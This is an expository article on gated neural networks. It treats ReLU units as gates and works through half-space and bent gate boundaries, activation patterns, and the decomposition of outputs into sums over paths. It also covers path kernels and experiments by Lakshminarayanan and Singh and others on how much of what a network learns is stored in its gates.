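# Gated neural networks and what their gate patterns reveal about learned representations

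## Gates, half-spaces and conditional computation

A gated neural network multiplies some of its signals by gates, which are numbers from zero to one that depend on the input. Many networks that aren't usually called gated also fit this definition because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which multiply their input by one when it is positive and by zero otherwise. For any one input, the parts of the network whose gates are zero contribute nothing to the output.

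### Units, weights and training

A neural network is a function built from many small pieces called units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The unit applies a simple non-linear function to this sum, called the pre-activation, and outputs the result. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the network's input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it. The last layer produces the answer, and the layers in between are called hidden layers. Without the non-linear function, many layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

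Training is the search for good weights, starting from random ones. A program runs examples with known answers through the network and combines the errors into a single number, the loss. It then uses calculus to compute the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step the opposite way. The program repeats this many thousands of times. No one specifies what an individual unit should respond to, so researchers have to study the trained network to find out.

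### The ReLU as a gate

A ReLU outputs its pre-activation $q$ if $q$ is positive and zero otherwise. One can write the same thing as a product:

$$\text{ReLU}(q) = q \cdot G(q), \qquad G(q) = 1 \text{ if } q > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, build their analysis of deep networks on this rewriting, which splits the unit into a linear part and a gate without changing the computation. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, had already pointed out that once the input has fixed which units are active, the rest of the computation is linear, so the network's only non-linearity is the choice of active units. They also reported that around half the hidden outputs are exactly zero with random starting weights, and that accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits,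 did not suffer until the share of zeros reached about 85%.

A unit with two inputs, weights 1 and 2, and bias −4 has the pre-activation $x_1 + 2x_2 - 4$. At the point (3, 1) this equals 1, so the gate is on and the unit outputs 1. At (1, 1) it equals −1, so the gate is off and the unit outputs 0. The boundary between the two cases is the line $x_1 + 2x_2 = 4$, which passes through (4, 0) and (0, 2). The gate is on at every point above and to the right of this line and off everywhere else, including on the line itself. With three inputs the boundary would be a plane, and with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image it is a flat surface of 783 dimensions. In general, such a boundary is called a hyperplane, and all the points on one side of it form a half-space.

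The gate records only which side of the line the input is on. The point (30, 10) opens the same gate as (3, 1), although the unit's output there is 46 instead of 1. Multiplying both weights and the bias by ten would leave the line where it is but make every output ten times larger. *Deep Gated Networks* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) gives an example where this matters for a whole network. In a ReLU network without biases, an input $x$ and its double $2x$ open the same gates in every layer. The output at $2x$ is therefore twice the output at $x$, and training cannot make the network output 1 for one of them and −1 for the other.

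### Why deeper gates bend

Units in the first layer receive the input directly, so their gates are half-spaces of the input space. A second-layer unit also has a flat boundary, but in the space of first-layer outputs, which have already passed through gates.

*Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) works through a small example. Two first-layer units have pre-activations $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$, and one second-layer unit adds their outputs and subtracts 1. Its gate therefore switches where

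$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 1.$$

Where both first-layer gates are on, the left side is $2x_1$, and the boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = ½$. Where only the gate of $x_1 + x_2$ is on, the boundary is $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, and where only the gate of $x_1 - x_2$ is on, it is $x_1 - x_2 = 1$. These pieces form a line with two kinks, at (½, ½) and (½, −½). The region where the gate is on cannot be a half-space, because (0, 2) and (0, −2) both switch the gate on but their midpoint, (0, 0), does not.

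Mathematicians call such a boundary a bent hyperplane. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) defines it as the set of inputs that the earlier layers map to points on the deeper unit's flat hyperplane. It bends only where an earlier gate switches, because within a region where no gate changes, every ReLU computes one fixed linear function of the input (*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, 2019). A deeper unit's boundary can also split into separate pieces, as in a three-unit example in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Describing a deep gate in terms of the input may therefore require a long list of cases, one for each combination of earlier gates.

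### Patterns and paths

The gates so far are hard, meaning they take the value 0 or 1. A soft gate can take any value in between. A common choice is $1/(1 + e^{-\beta q})$, where $\beta$ controls the steepness. With $\beta = 4$, a pre-activation of 0.5 gives a gate of about 0.88 and a pre-activation of −0.5 gives about 0.12. As $\beta$ grows, the soft gate approaches the hard one. Soft gates are easier to train because a small change in the weights changes the gate only slightly, but hard gates are easier to interpret because each is either fully on or fully off.

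The activation pattern of an input is the list of which gates are on and which are off. A network with $n$ hard gates has $2^n$ possible patterns, but not all of them need occur. In the three-unit example above, only seven of the eight occur, because when both first-layer gates are off, the second-layer pre-activation is −1 and the second-layer gate must also be off. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports that in large networks a much smaller fraction of the possible patterns occurs. It also cautions that different patterns need not mean different functions. If an entire layer is off, gates in other layers can flip without changing the output.

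A path is a chain of units from input to output, one from each hidden layer, and it is active when all its gates are open. A network with two hidden layers of three units each has nine paths. (Lakshminarayanan and Singh also count the input coordinate where a path begins, so they would get eighteen for a network with two inputs.) If an input opens two gates in the first hidden layer and one in the second, two of the nine paths are active. The open gates and the weights that connect them form the active sub-network for that input, and the network's output is the sum of the active paths' contributions. The number of paths grows quickly with depth, so four hidden layers of 100 units each contain 400 gates and 100 million paths.

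*Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) defines a path's active region as the set of inputs that activate the path. An activation pattern specifies the state of every gate in the network, whereas a path is active whenever all the gates along it are on, regardless of the others. A path's active region is therefore a union of many pattern regions. In an ordinary ReLU network, this region can be disconnected because gates in deeper layers depend nonlinearly on the input. The paper constructs a network with a single input in which one path is active between 0.5 and 1.5 and again between 2.5 and 3.5, but inactive in between.

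### Kernels and feature learning

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Each input is described by a list of numbers, called its features, and the score is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. A kernel method makes a prediction for a new input by comparing it with every training example and adding up the scores, each multiplied by a learned coefficient. These scores contain all the information the method can use about an input. One possible feature list has a 1 for each active path and a 0 for each inactive one, so the score is the number of paths active for both inputs. Lorik and colleagues call this the overlap kernel. Computing it doesn't require listing the paths, because the number of shared active paths is the product of the number of shared open gates in each layer. If two inputs share one open gate in the first hidden layer and two in the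 second, they share 1 × 2 = 2 active paths.

A network whose features stay fixed during training, while only the weight given to each feature changes, is a kernel method. Neural tangent kernel theory shows that networks trained by gradient descent approach this condition as their layers become infinitely wide, given suitable random starting weights. This infinite-width account leaves out feature learning, in which the features themselves change during training. Lakshminarayanan and Singh observe that path features change only when a gate switches for some training example.

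### From experts to conditional computation

Researchers used gates to divide work among parts of a network before deep ReLU networks existed. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) addressed interference, which occurs when a single network learns several subtasks and weight changes that help with one can worsen its performance on another. The paper proposed separate expert networks and a gating network that takes the input and assigns each expert a proportion $p_i$, with the proportions summing to one.

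Much depended on how they measured the error. If one scores the blended output, each expert has to cancel whatever error the others leave behind, and many experts end up involved in every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead scored each expert on the whole answer by itself and averaged the errors in the proportions $p_i$. An expert that does better than the average on a case then gains responsibility for it, and training tends to leave one expert per case. (A logarithmic variant worked better still, and they used it in their simulations.)

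"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" tested its gated system on four vowels spoken by 75 people, with two acoustic frequencies as the input. Each expert could draw only a single straight decision line. Mixtures of four and eight experts reached 90% accuracy on new speakers, the same as ordinary networks of similar size, but needed about 1,100 passes through the data where the ordinary networks needed 2,200 or more. In every run only two or three experts remained in use, and different experts specialised in different pairs of easily confused vowels. Because the input had only two dimensions, one could plot the gating network's boundary and see how the experts divided the task, which makes this a very early, and very easy, case of interpreting a network by its gates.

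Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, write the output as a sum of all the experts' outputs, each multiplied by its gate. Because the gates are soft and never exactly zero, every expert has to run, so the system saves no arithmetic.

Yoshua Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) proposed conditional computation, which uses gates to make networks much larger without a matching increase in computation. He modeled the idea on decision trees, where each answer rules out a branch, so prediction time can grow with only the logarithm of the tree's size. He wanted gates that output exact zeros so that a computer could skip whatever they multiply. A decision tree sends each input down a single branch, but Bengio wanted gates to turn on in many different combinations, so that what the network learns about one factor in the data carries over to inputs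 that differ in other factors.

Hard gates were difficult to train because a hard gate is flat on both sides of its threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't tell which way to move it. An ordinary ReLU avoids this problem because the same weights set both the gate and the pre-activation, and the gradient reaches them through the pre-activation whenever the gate is on. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) compared several solutions, most of which add randomness to the gates. The test network had 2,000 hidden units on its main path and a smaller gating network that kept each unit on for about 10% of inputs, so only about 200 needed computing at a time. On MNIST, the simplest solution, which treats the threshold as the identity function when computing gradients,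 gave the lowest test error, 1.39%, against 1.60% for a gating network of plain ReLUs. MNIST is an easy test, and the network had only one gated layer. Later work, such as *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015), used gates to switch whole blocks of units, and the routers in many current language models select experts on the same principle.

### Skipping work and describing it

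An ordinary ReLU network gets little of this saving, because finding out whether a gate is off requires computing the pre-activation, which is most of the computation that skipping the unit would save. *Low-Rank Approximations for Conditional Feedforward Computation in Deep Neural Networks* (2013) uses an approximation of each layer's weights that takes less computation to predict which units will output zero before they are computed in full. Without such a prediction, the network computes everything and multiplies some of it by zero. Describing its gates as off therefore describes the calculation and does not imply that the hardware skips any of it.

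Gates follow the same algebra whether they are used to save computation or to interpret a network. Bengio and colleagues made the units on their main path linear by analogy with the ReLU, which they regarded as a non-linear gate times a linear expert. When a gate is zero, the output is the same whether the computer skips the multiplication or carries it out. Speeding up a network requires gates that take little compute to evaluate and are mostly off. The settings of such gates may not mean anything, though, and someone who wants to understand the network needs settings that do.

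There is some reason to expect that gate patterns are meaningful. In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) recorded which units were on for each input as a string of zeros and ones, and found that images of the same digit gave similar strings. But this similarity doesn't explain the network's decisions. Even if a network can be split exactly into 100 million paths, each with a known region and a known contribution, a person with the whole list may still not understand why it mistook a 4 for a 9. Mathematics can show that the decomposition is exact, but whether anyone can understand the pieces has to be tested separately. Both questions matter when judging what we can learn about a network from which of its gates are on.

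## Writing a network's output as a sum over paths

Multiplying out a ReLU network's arithmetic separates its gates from its weights. Take a network with one hidden layer, no biases and a single output. Hidden unit $i$ multiplies each input coordinate $x_j$ by a weight $w_{ij}$ and adds up the products. Its gate $G_i(x)$ passes or blocks this sum, and the output layer multiplies whatever passes by a weight $u_i$. The output is therefore

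$$f(x) = \sum_i u_i\, G_i(x) \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j = \sum_{i,j} x_j \cdot G_i(x) \cdot w_{ij}\, u_i.$$

Each term on the right belongs to one route through the network, from coordinate $j$ through unit $i$ to the output. In a network with two hidden layers, the second layer receives the first layer's outputs in place of the $x_j$. Those outputs are already sums of this kind, so every term gains one more gate and one more weight. After any number of hidden layers,

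$$f(x) = \sum_{p} x_{p} \cdot A_p(x) \cdot v_p,$$

where $p$ runs over the paths, $x_p$ is the input coordinate at which path $p$ begins, $A_p(x)$ is the product of the gates along it, and $v_p$ is its path value, the product of its weights. $A_p(x)$ is 1 if the path is active and 0 otherwise. The output is thus the sum, over the active paths, of the path value times the input signal.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh call the products $x_p A_p(x)$ the neural path features of the input, and they write the output as the inner product of these features with the path values. The derivation only rewrites each ReLU as a gate times its pre-activation and multiplies out the result, so the formula is exact for every input and for any weights, trained or random. It has the form of a linear model with one coefficient per path, but an ordinary ReLU network uses the same weights to set its gates, so changing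 one weight can change the features as well as the coefficients.

Biases add paths that start from a constant. A bias is a weight on a signal that always equals 1, which Lorik and colleagues carry through the network with one extra unit per layer. A bias path enters at the unit whose bias it carries and continues through open gates to the output. Its value is the bias times the weights that follow it on the path.

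In *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) separate the paths that start at an input from those that start at a bias. For all inputs with the same activation pattern, the network computes $Mx + b$. Each entry of $M$ is the sum of the values of the active paths from one input coordinate to one output, and each entry of $b$ is the sum of the values of the active paths from biases to one output. One of their examples has two hidden layers of three units each, with three gates open in the first layer and two in the second. Six active paths connect each input coordinate to each output, so each entry of $M$ is a sum of six products of three weights.

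Path values are far from independent of one another. The weights determine all of them, and a network with 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 108,500 weights (leaving out biases) but 78.4 billion paths, counting paths from different input pixels separately. Alexandr and Montúfar's smallest case has two inputs, one open gate and two outputs, giving four active paths whose values satisfy $M_{11}M_{22} = M_{12}M_{21}$. Three non-zero values therefore determine the fourth. More generally, if some layer has only $r$ open gates, $M$ has rank at most $r$, so the outputs depend on the input only through $r$ weighted sums of its coordinates.

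### A worked example

Consider a network with a single number $x$ as its input and three units in its first hidden layer:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x-1), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x-2).$$

A single second-layer unit, which is also the output, computes $g = \text{ReLU}(h_1 - 2h_2 + 2h_3 - 0.5)$.

At $x = 1$, only the gates of $h_1$ and $g$ are open. The path through $h_1$ has value 1 and contributes 1, the bias of $g$ contributes −0.5, and the output is 0.5. At $x = 3$ all four gates are open. The paths from $x$ through $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ have values 1, −2 and 2, so they contribute 3, −6 and 6. The bias of $h_2$ is −1 and passes through a weight of −2, which gives 2. The bias of $h_3$ gives −4 and the bias of $g$ gives −0.5. The total is

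$$3 - 6 + 6 + 2 - 4 - 0.5 = 0.5.$$

The network produces the same output for both inputs, but through different paths. A short table can describe the network's full behavior.

| Input | Open gates | Active paths from $x$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x \le 0$ | none | none | 0 |
| $0 < x \le 0.5$ | $h_1$ | none | 0 |
| $0.5 < x \le 1$ | $h_1, g$ | through $h_1$ | $x - 0.5$ |
| $1 < x < 1.5$ | $h_1, h_2, g$ | through $h_1$ and $h_2$ | $1.5 - x$ |
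| $1.5 \le x \le 2$ | $h_1, h_2$ | none | 0 |
| $2 < x \le 2.5$ | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | none | 0 |
| $x > 2.5$ | all four | through $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ | $x - 2.5$ |

The path through $h_1$ is active between 0.5 and 1.5 and again above 2.5, so its region has two pieces. In the gap between them, $h_1$ is on but $g$ is off. Adding a fourth first-layer unit, ReLU($x - 3$), with a weight of −2 into $g$ would end the upper piece at 3.5 and give the same region as the example by Lorik and colleagues.

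### Sharing a pattern and sharing a path

Each row of the table is one activation pattern, and the inputs in each row form an unbroken interval. With more input dimensions, the inputs that share a pattern form a convex region, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* proves this layer by layer. Each first-layer gate restricts the input to one side of a hyperplane. Once the first layer's gates are fixed, the second layer's pre-activations are linear in the input, so each second-layer gate also restricts it to one side of a hyperplane. The same argument applies to each later layer. The inputs that share a pattern are those that satisfy all of these restrictions, and they form a convex region because each side of a hyperplane is convex and intersections of convex sets are convex.

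A path fixes only the gates along it. The path through $h_1$ requires $h_1$ and $g$ to be on and leaves $h_2$ and $h_3$ free, which allows four patterns. Only three occur, because $h_3$ is never on when $h_2$ is off. With $L$ hidden layers of $m$ units each, a path leaves $(m-1)L$ gates free, so its region can be a union of up to $2^{(m-1)L}$ pattern regions. This union may not be convex, even though each pattern region is.

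The region where a path is active can also change abruptly with the weights. Lorik and colleagues describe a network with two inputs in which one path is active on the right half of the plane. When a single weight passes through zero, the region shrinks at once to the upper right quarter. A description of what a path responds to could therefore become wrong after a very small training step.

Inputs with the same pattern share their whole active sub-network, and the network applies one linear function to all of them. Inputs that share one active path may have little else in common. For example, the path through $h_1$ contributes its value times $x$ at both $x = 1$ and $x = 3$, but it is one of two contributions at $x = 1$ and one of six at $x = 3$.

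A network with $L$ hidden layers of $m$ units has $m^L$ paths through those layers and up to $2^{mL}$ gate patterns. With four hidden layers of 100 units, that is 100 million paths and up to about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$ patterns. Lorik and colleagues argue, based on these counts, that path regions are the better tool for studying what a network learns. They also point out that path regions have simpler boundaries if each gate is active on a half-space of the input, because a path then needs only $L$ conditions, while a pattern needs $mL$. Ordinary ReLU networks don't have this advantage. The comparison of counts depends on how many of the possible patterns actually occur.

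### How many patterns occur

Deep networks can have enormous numbers of regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, describe a construction by Telgarsky that computes a sawtooth function with $2^n$ teeth using $3n + 4$ units, so three more units double the number of teeth. When they added a little random noise to its weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared. At the other extreme, a network with all its weights and biases set to zero has a single region. Hanin and Rolnick investigated where ordinary networks fall between these extremes.

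They counted linear regions, the stretches of input space on which the network computes one linear function. A network never has more linear regions than pattern regions, and it can have fewer. The example above has seven pattern regions but five linear ones, because two neighboring patterns give zero output below 0.5 and two more do so between 1.5 and 2.5.

Their main result for a line through input space is that the average number of regions in a network with random starting weights is proportional to its number of units. Adding a layer doesn't usually multiply the number of regions, because a unit adds a boundary only where its pre-activation crosses zero, and many crossings require both large swings and a bias in the right range. In the worked example, $h_1 - 2h_2 + 2h_3$ rises to 1, falls back to 0 and then rises for good. The bias of −0.5 makes $g$ switch at three points because 0.5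 lies between 0 and 1. With a bias of −1.5, $g$ would switch only once, and with +0.5 it would never switch. Random weights seldom produce large swings and well-placed biases together, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of boundaries, whatever its layer.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, by the same two researchers, extends the result to inputs with $d$ dimensions. For a network with $N$ hidden units, where $N$ is at least $d$, the expected number of pattern regions per unit of volume is at most

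$$\frac{(TN)^{d}}{d!}.$$

The constant $T$ depends on how steeply the pre-activations change with the input and how tightly the biases cluster. The proof assumes that both quantities stay bounded and that the weights and biases are random, with a smooth spread of values. Depth affects the formula only through $T$. A network with a single hidden layer gives a similar count, because $N$ lines in general position cut a plane into $1 + N + N(N-1)/2$ pieces. For 96 units this is 4,657, and the approximation $N^2/2$ gives 4,608.

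The bound need not hold during training, since training could make the slopes larger, so the two papers measured what happens. On MNIST, Hanin and Rolnick counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started very close to the number of units, dipped slightly early in training and then rebounded, staying within a small constant factor of the number of units throughout. They also counted regions on flat slices through the origin and two training images, where the count started at about $N^2/2$ and followed the same course over 20 passes through the data. They then tried to force the count up by training a network with three layers of 32 units to memorize random labels for points in a plane. The network started with about 4,608 regions and gained more as it memorized more, but the count never grew by more than a small factor, and training failed on the hardest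 version of the task.

When a network has fewer units than input dimensions, the theorem's bound becomes $2^N$, which rules out nothing. This is true of a 96-unit network on 784-pixel images, so the evidence that such a network has few patterns comes from measurements on lines and planes through the input space, not from the whole space. Within a plane, the result weakens the argument for preferring paths because there are fewer of them than patterns. Four layers of 100 units would have around 80,000 patterns there, far fewer than their 100 million paths.

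Later work supports the average-case picture. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that shallow networks had slightly more regions than deep ones in some of the experiments. *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (2021) studies maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, and finds that the number of regions again depends more on the total number of units than on depth. In deep maxout networks, training increased this number moderately, especially around the training data.

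In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) measure the density of region boundaries around the data, averaged over small random shifts of the biases. They prove that this density is lower in networks whose hidden layers represent the data in fewer dimensions. They also discuss experiments by Humayun and colleagues and run similar ones. In these experiments, the number of regions near the data falls sharply late in training, while the network becomes harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. Hanin and Rolnick's finding that the number of regions barely changes may therefore hold for lines and planes early in training, but not close to the data after very long training.

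### Counting shared paths

The overlap kernel counts the paths that are active for both of two inputs, $x$ and $x'$. Write $G_{l,i}(x)$ for the gate of unit $i$ in layer $l$. A path is active for both inputs if the product $G_{l,i}(x)\,G_{l,i}(x')$ is 1 at every unit along it, so

$$\Lambda(x, x') = \sum_{(i_1, \dots, i_L)} \; \prod_{l=1}^{L} G_{l,i_l}(x)\, G_{l,i_l}(x') = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} G_{l,i}(x)\, G_{l,i}(x').$$

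The second step works because a path can combine any unit in one layer with any unit in the next. For four layers of 100 units, the left-hand side has 100 million terms, while computing the right-hand side takes 400 comparisons and three multiplications.

Suppose two inputs each open 50 gates in each of four layers and have 30 of them in common per layer. Each input has $50^4$, or 6.25 million, active paths, and they share $30^4$, or 810,000. They therefore share 60% of their open gates in each layer but only 13% of their active paths. In *Deep Gated Networks*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh use this exponential decline with depth to explain why adding layers helps training up to a point. Added layers make the active sub-networks of different inputs less alike, which makes it easier to fit different outputs to them. But if the layers don't also become wider, random variation in the starting weights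 has a growing effect and eventually outweighs the benefit.

The neural path kernel also takes account of the inputs themselves. It is the inner product of two inputs' lists of neural path features. In a network without biases, every chain of hidden units can start from any input coordinate, so the sum splits into two factors:

$$H(x, x') = \Big(\sum_j x_j x'_j\Big) \cdot \Lambda(x, x').$$

The first factor is the ordinary inner product of the inputs and the second is the overlap. The kernel is zero if the inputs are at right angles or if they share no open gate in at least one layer.

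Lakshminarayanan and Singh connect this kernel to the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by how similarly a small change in the weights would move their outputs. They take gates that stay fixed and draw the weights at random, independently of the gates, as either $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$. A small change in a weight affects an output through every active path that contains it. For two different paths these effects cancel on average because their signs are random, so only the paths that both inputs share count. A path through $L$ hidden layers has $L+1$ weights, and its value changes at a rate of $\sigma^L$ in size with respect to each. The average tangent kernel is therefore

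$$(L+1)\,\sigma^{2L}\, H(x, x'),$$

and as the layers become infinitely wide, the tangent kernel itself approaches this value. With fixed gates, then, the similarity that governs training in a very wide network is the neural path kernel times a constant. In an ordinary ReLU network the assumption of independence fails, because the weights that carry the signal also set the gates.

### Whether the sum explains anything

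One objection to the decomposition is that no one would learn much from reading a list of 100 million paths. The individual entries are hard to interpret even in a tiny network. At $x = 3$ in the worked example, the absolute values of the six contributions add up to 21.5, but the contributions mostly cancel, leaving an output of 0.5. It is also hard to test a single path by removing it, because deleting a weight removes every path that uses it. In the network with 784 inputs, the weight from one pixel to one first-layer unit lies on a million paths.

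Lakshminarayanan and Singh are more optimistic. They argue that splitting a network into paths makes its inner workings interpretable, because the network stores information about each input in the set of paths that the input activates. But their experiments measure accuracy and kernel properties, not whether a person can use the paths to explain a decision.

A better reply to the objection is that one can use the decomposition without listing its terms. The open gates for an input to a network with four layers of 100 units fit in a string of 400 zeros and ones, and the overlap formula compares two such strings directly. One can also add up paths in groups. The total contribution of all the paths through a unit, including the bias paths, is the unit's output times the rate at which the final output changes with it while the gates stay fixed. At $x = 3$, the unit $h_2$ outputs 2 and has a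 weight of −2 into $g$, so its paths contribute −4 in total, which is the sum of their separate contributions, −6 and 2. Path values also have an advantage over single weights, because they stay the same when one doubles the weights and bias going into a ReLU and halves the weights coming out of it. This rescaling doesn't change the gates or what the network computes either.

This reply answers the complaint about the number of terms, but only part of the complaint about explanation. The overlap kernel ignores path values, so it can show that a network treats two inputs alike without showing what it does with them. In the worked example, the inputs 0.75 and 1 have identical gates, but their outputs are 0.25 and 0.5. Even a complete list of shared gates doesn't show what the inputs that turn them on have in common. Finding that out requires describing the regions where the gates are on, and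 in a ReLU network these regions can bend and break into pieces. Lorik and colleagues therefore turned to linear gating networks, where every path region is convex. It is also possible that most of what a network learns is in the path values rather than the gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested this by freezing the gates and training the remaining weights from scratch.

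## How much of what a network learns is stored in its gates

The pattern of open and closed gates in a trained network can be enough to classify images, without the values that pass through the gates. Srivastava and colleagues found that images of the same digit produce similar patterns, then used the patterns from the last hidden layer to classify MNIST images. For each test image, they found the stored images with the most similar patterns and took a vote among their labels. With a ReLU network, this method misclassified 158 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 161 for the network's own output.

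A map that placed similar strings close together had ten clusters, one for each digit. Some images that the network misclassified lay in the cluster of the wrong digit, such as 4s among the 9s. The same layer of an untrained network showed no visible structure, so the clusters came from training.

Accuracy fell more on harder tasks when only the gates were kept. Srivastava and colleagues tested networks of maxout units on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. In these networks, the string records which of each unit's weighted sums was largest. On CIFAR-10, voting with the strings gave an error of 11.4%, compared with 9.6% for voting with the layer's actual outputs and 9.9% for the network itself. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding errors were 43.6%, 37.5% and 34.5%.

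These results don't establish that what the network learned is stored in its gates. The last hidden layer of an accurate classifier has to separate the classes, so almost anything computed from that layer will reflect the class. In a ReLU network, the same weights also set both the gate and the signal, so observing the trained network can't reveal which of the two had to be learned. Finding out requires a network in which one can be trained without the other.

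### Separating the gates from the values

Lakshminarayanan and Singh built such a network, the deep gated network (DGN). It consists of two networks of the same shape that both receive the input. The gating network is an ordinary ReLU network whose pre-activations set the gates. Each unit in the value network multiplies its own weighted sum by the gate of the matching unit in the gating network. Only the value network produces an output.

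Suppose a gating unit has the pre-activation $x_1 + 2x_2 - 4$ and the matching value unit computes $x_2 - x_1$. At (3, 1) the gate is open, so the output is −2, whereas a ReLU's output is never negative. At (0, 1) the value unit computes 1, but the gate is closed, so the output is 0.

The output is still a sum over active paths. The gating weights now determine which paths are active, and the value weights determine the path values, so an experimenter can freeze one set and train the other. Lakshminarayanan and Singh compared several arrangements:

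- With random gates, the gating weights are random and never change. Only the value weights learn.
- With frozen learned gates, the gating network is a copy of a trained ReLU network. The value weights start again from random numbers and learn while the gates stay fixed.
- With separately learned gates, both networks start from independent random weights and learn together. The gates are soft, with $\beta = 4$, because hard gates would pass no gradient to the gating network.

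Their main test used CIFAR-10 and a convolutional network, whose units respond to small patches of the image and share weights across positions. The network had four convolutional layers, a global pooling step that averages each channel over the whole image, and a final hidden layer of 256 units. They trained it with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Random gates gave a test accuracy of 67.1%, separately learned gates 77.1%, frozen learned gates 79.7%, and the ordinary ReLU network 80.3%. Every version fitted the training images almost perfectly, so the versions differed mainly in how well they handled new images. Each figure is an average over five runs of the best test accuracy in each run, which probably makes all the figures slightly too high.

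Retraining the values from scratch behind learned gates lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, while replacing the learned gates with random ones lowered it by 13. Lakshminarayanan and Singh concluded that almost all the useful information is stored in the gates.

The copied gates also did better than the separately learned ones, by 2.6 points. Using one set of weights for both jobs may help a network find good gates, though the soft gates could account for some of the difference. On MNIST, with a fully connected network instead of a convolutional one, the network with separately learned gates did as well as the ReLU network.

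### Gates at different stages of training

An infinitely wide convolutional network is a useful comparison because its features stay fixed during training. Arora and colleagues had computed its kernel and reported 77.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ordinary convolutional networks, which have finite width, did better, and the theory of infinite width could not explain why. Lakshminarayanan and Singh attributed this advantage to finite width combined with learned gates, because their finite-width network scored ten points below the kernel with random gates but above it with frozen learned gates. The separately learned gates fit this explanation less well because they scored 77.1%, just below the kernel, and Lakshminarayanan and Singh left them out of this comparison.

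A further experiment tracked when the gates become useful during training. The ReLU network was trained for 60 passes through the data, and a copy was saved after every ten. Each copy then served as a frozen gating network while new values were trained. Accuracy was 72% with gates from the tenth pass and rose with each later copy, reaching 79.4% with gates from the sixtieth.

This seems at odds with what Srivastava and colleagues found on MNIST. At the start of training, the average unit's gate switched for about 20% of the training images between one pass and the next. This fell below 5% after roughly three passes and kept falling. They described the rest of training as fine-tuning sub-networks that were already assigned to their images. MNIST is easier than CIFAR-10, which may explain part of the difference. Small changes in the gates also affect a larger share of paths. If 5% of an input's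 open gates close in each of four layers, the input loses about 19% of its active paths, and such changes can accumulate over many passes.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh looked at the changing paths more directly by training a network to distinguish 4s from 7s. At intervals, they computed the neural path kernel, the similarity score based on shared active paths, for 200 of the images and measured how well it matched the labels. The match improved during training. Since the images didn't change, the improvement had to come from changes in how their active paths overlapped.

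### What fixed gates determine in a very wide network

Lakshminarayanan and Singh proved that, at the start of training, the tangent kernel of a very wide deep gated network with fixed gates and $L$ hidden layers is the neural path kernel times the constant $(L+1)\,\sigma^{2L}$. They assumed that the value weights start at random as $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$, independently of the gating weights, and that $\sigma$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ as the layer width $m$ grows.

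Random gates are open about half the time, so $\sigma = \sqrt{2/m}$ shrinks just fast enough to offset the growing number of paths. Four layers of 100 units with 50 open gates in each have $50^4 = 6.25$ million active paths, and multiplying this by $\sigma^{8} = 0.02^4$ gives 1.

Since very wide networks behave like kernel methods, the theorem implies that when the gates are fixed, the inputs and the path overlaps determine how quickly the network fits its training data and how well it generalizes. Two gating networks that produce the same overlaps would lead to the same results, even if their individual gates were completely different.

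An ordinary ReLU network violates the independence assumption, but Lakshminarayanan and Singh gave two reasons why this may not matter much. In their experiments, networks with random gates scored 67.1% whether the value weights started as a copy of the gating weights or were drawn independently. And in very wide networks, each unit's activation changes only by order $1/\sqrt{m}$ during training, so the gates are nearly fixed. But a network whose gates hardly move can't gain the 13 points that learned gates added on CIFAR-10. The theorem describes what the values can learn with a given set of gates, but doesn't explain how training finds good gates.

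### The case for the linear weights

Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, had already separated gates from weights in a network with one hidden layer. Their gates are random and fixed, and the output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} G_i(x) \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j,$$

where $k$ is the number of hidden units. (The output weights add nothing here because one can absorb them into the $w_{ij}$.) With the gates fixed, $f$ is linear in the weights, so minimizing the squared error is ordinary linear regression. This removes the main obstacle to proving that training succeeds.

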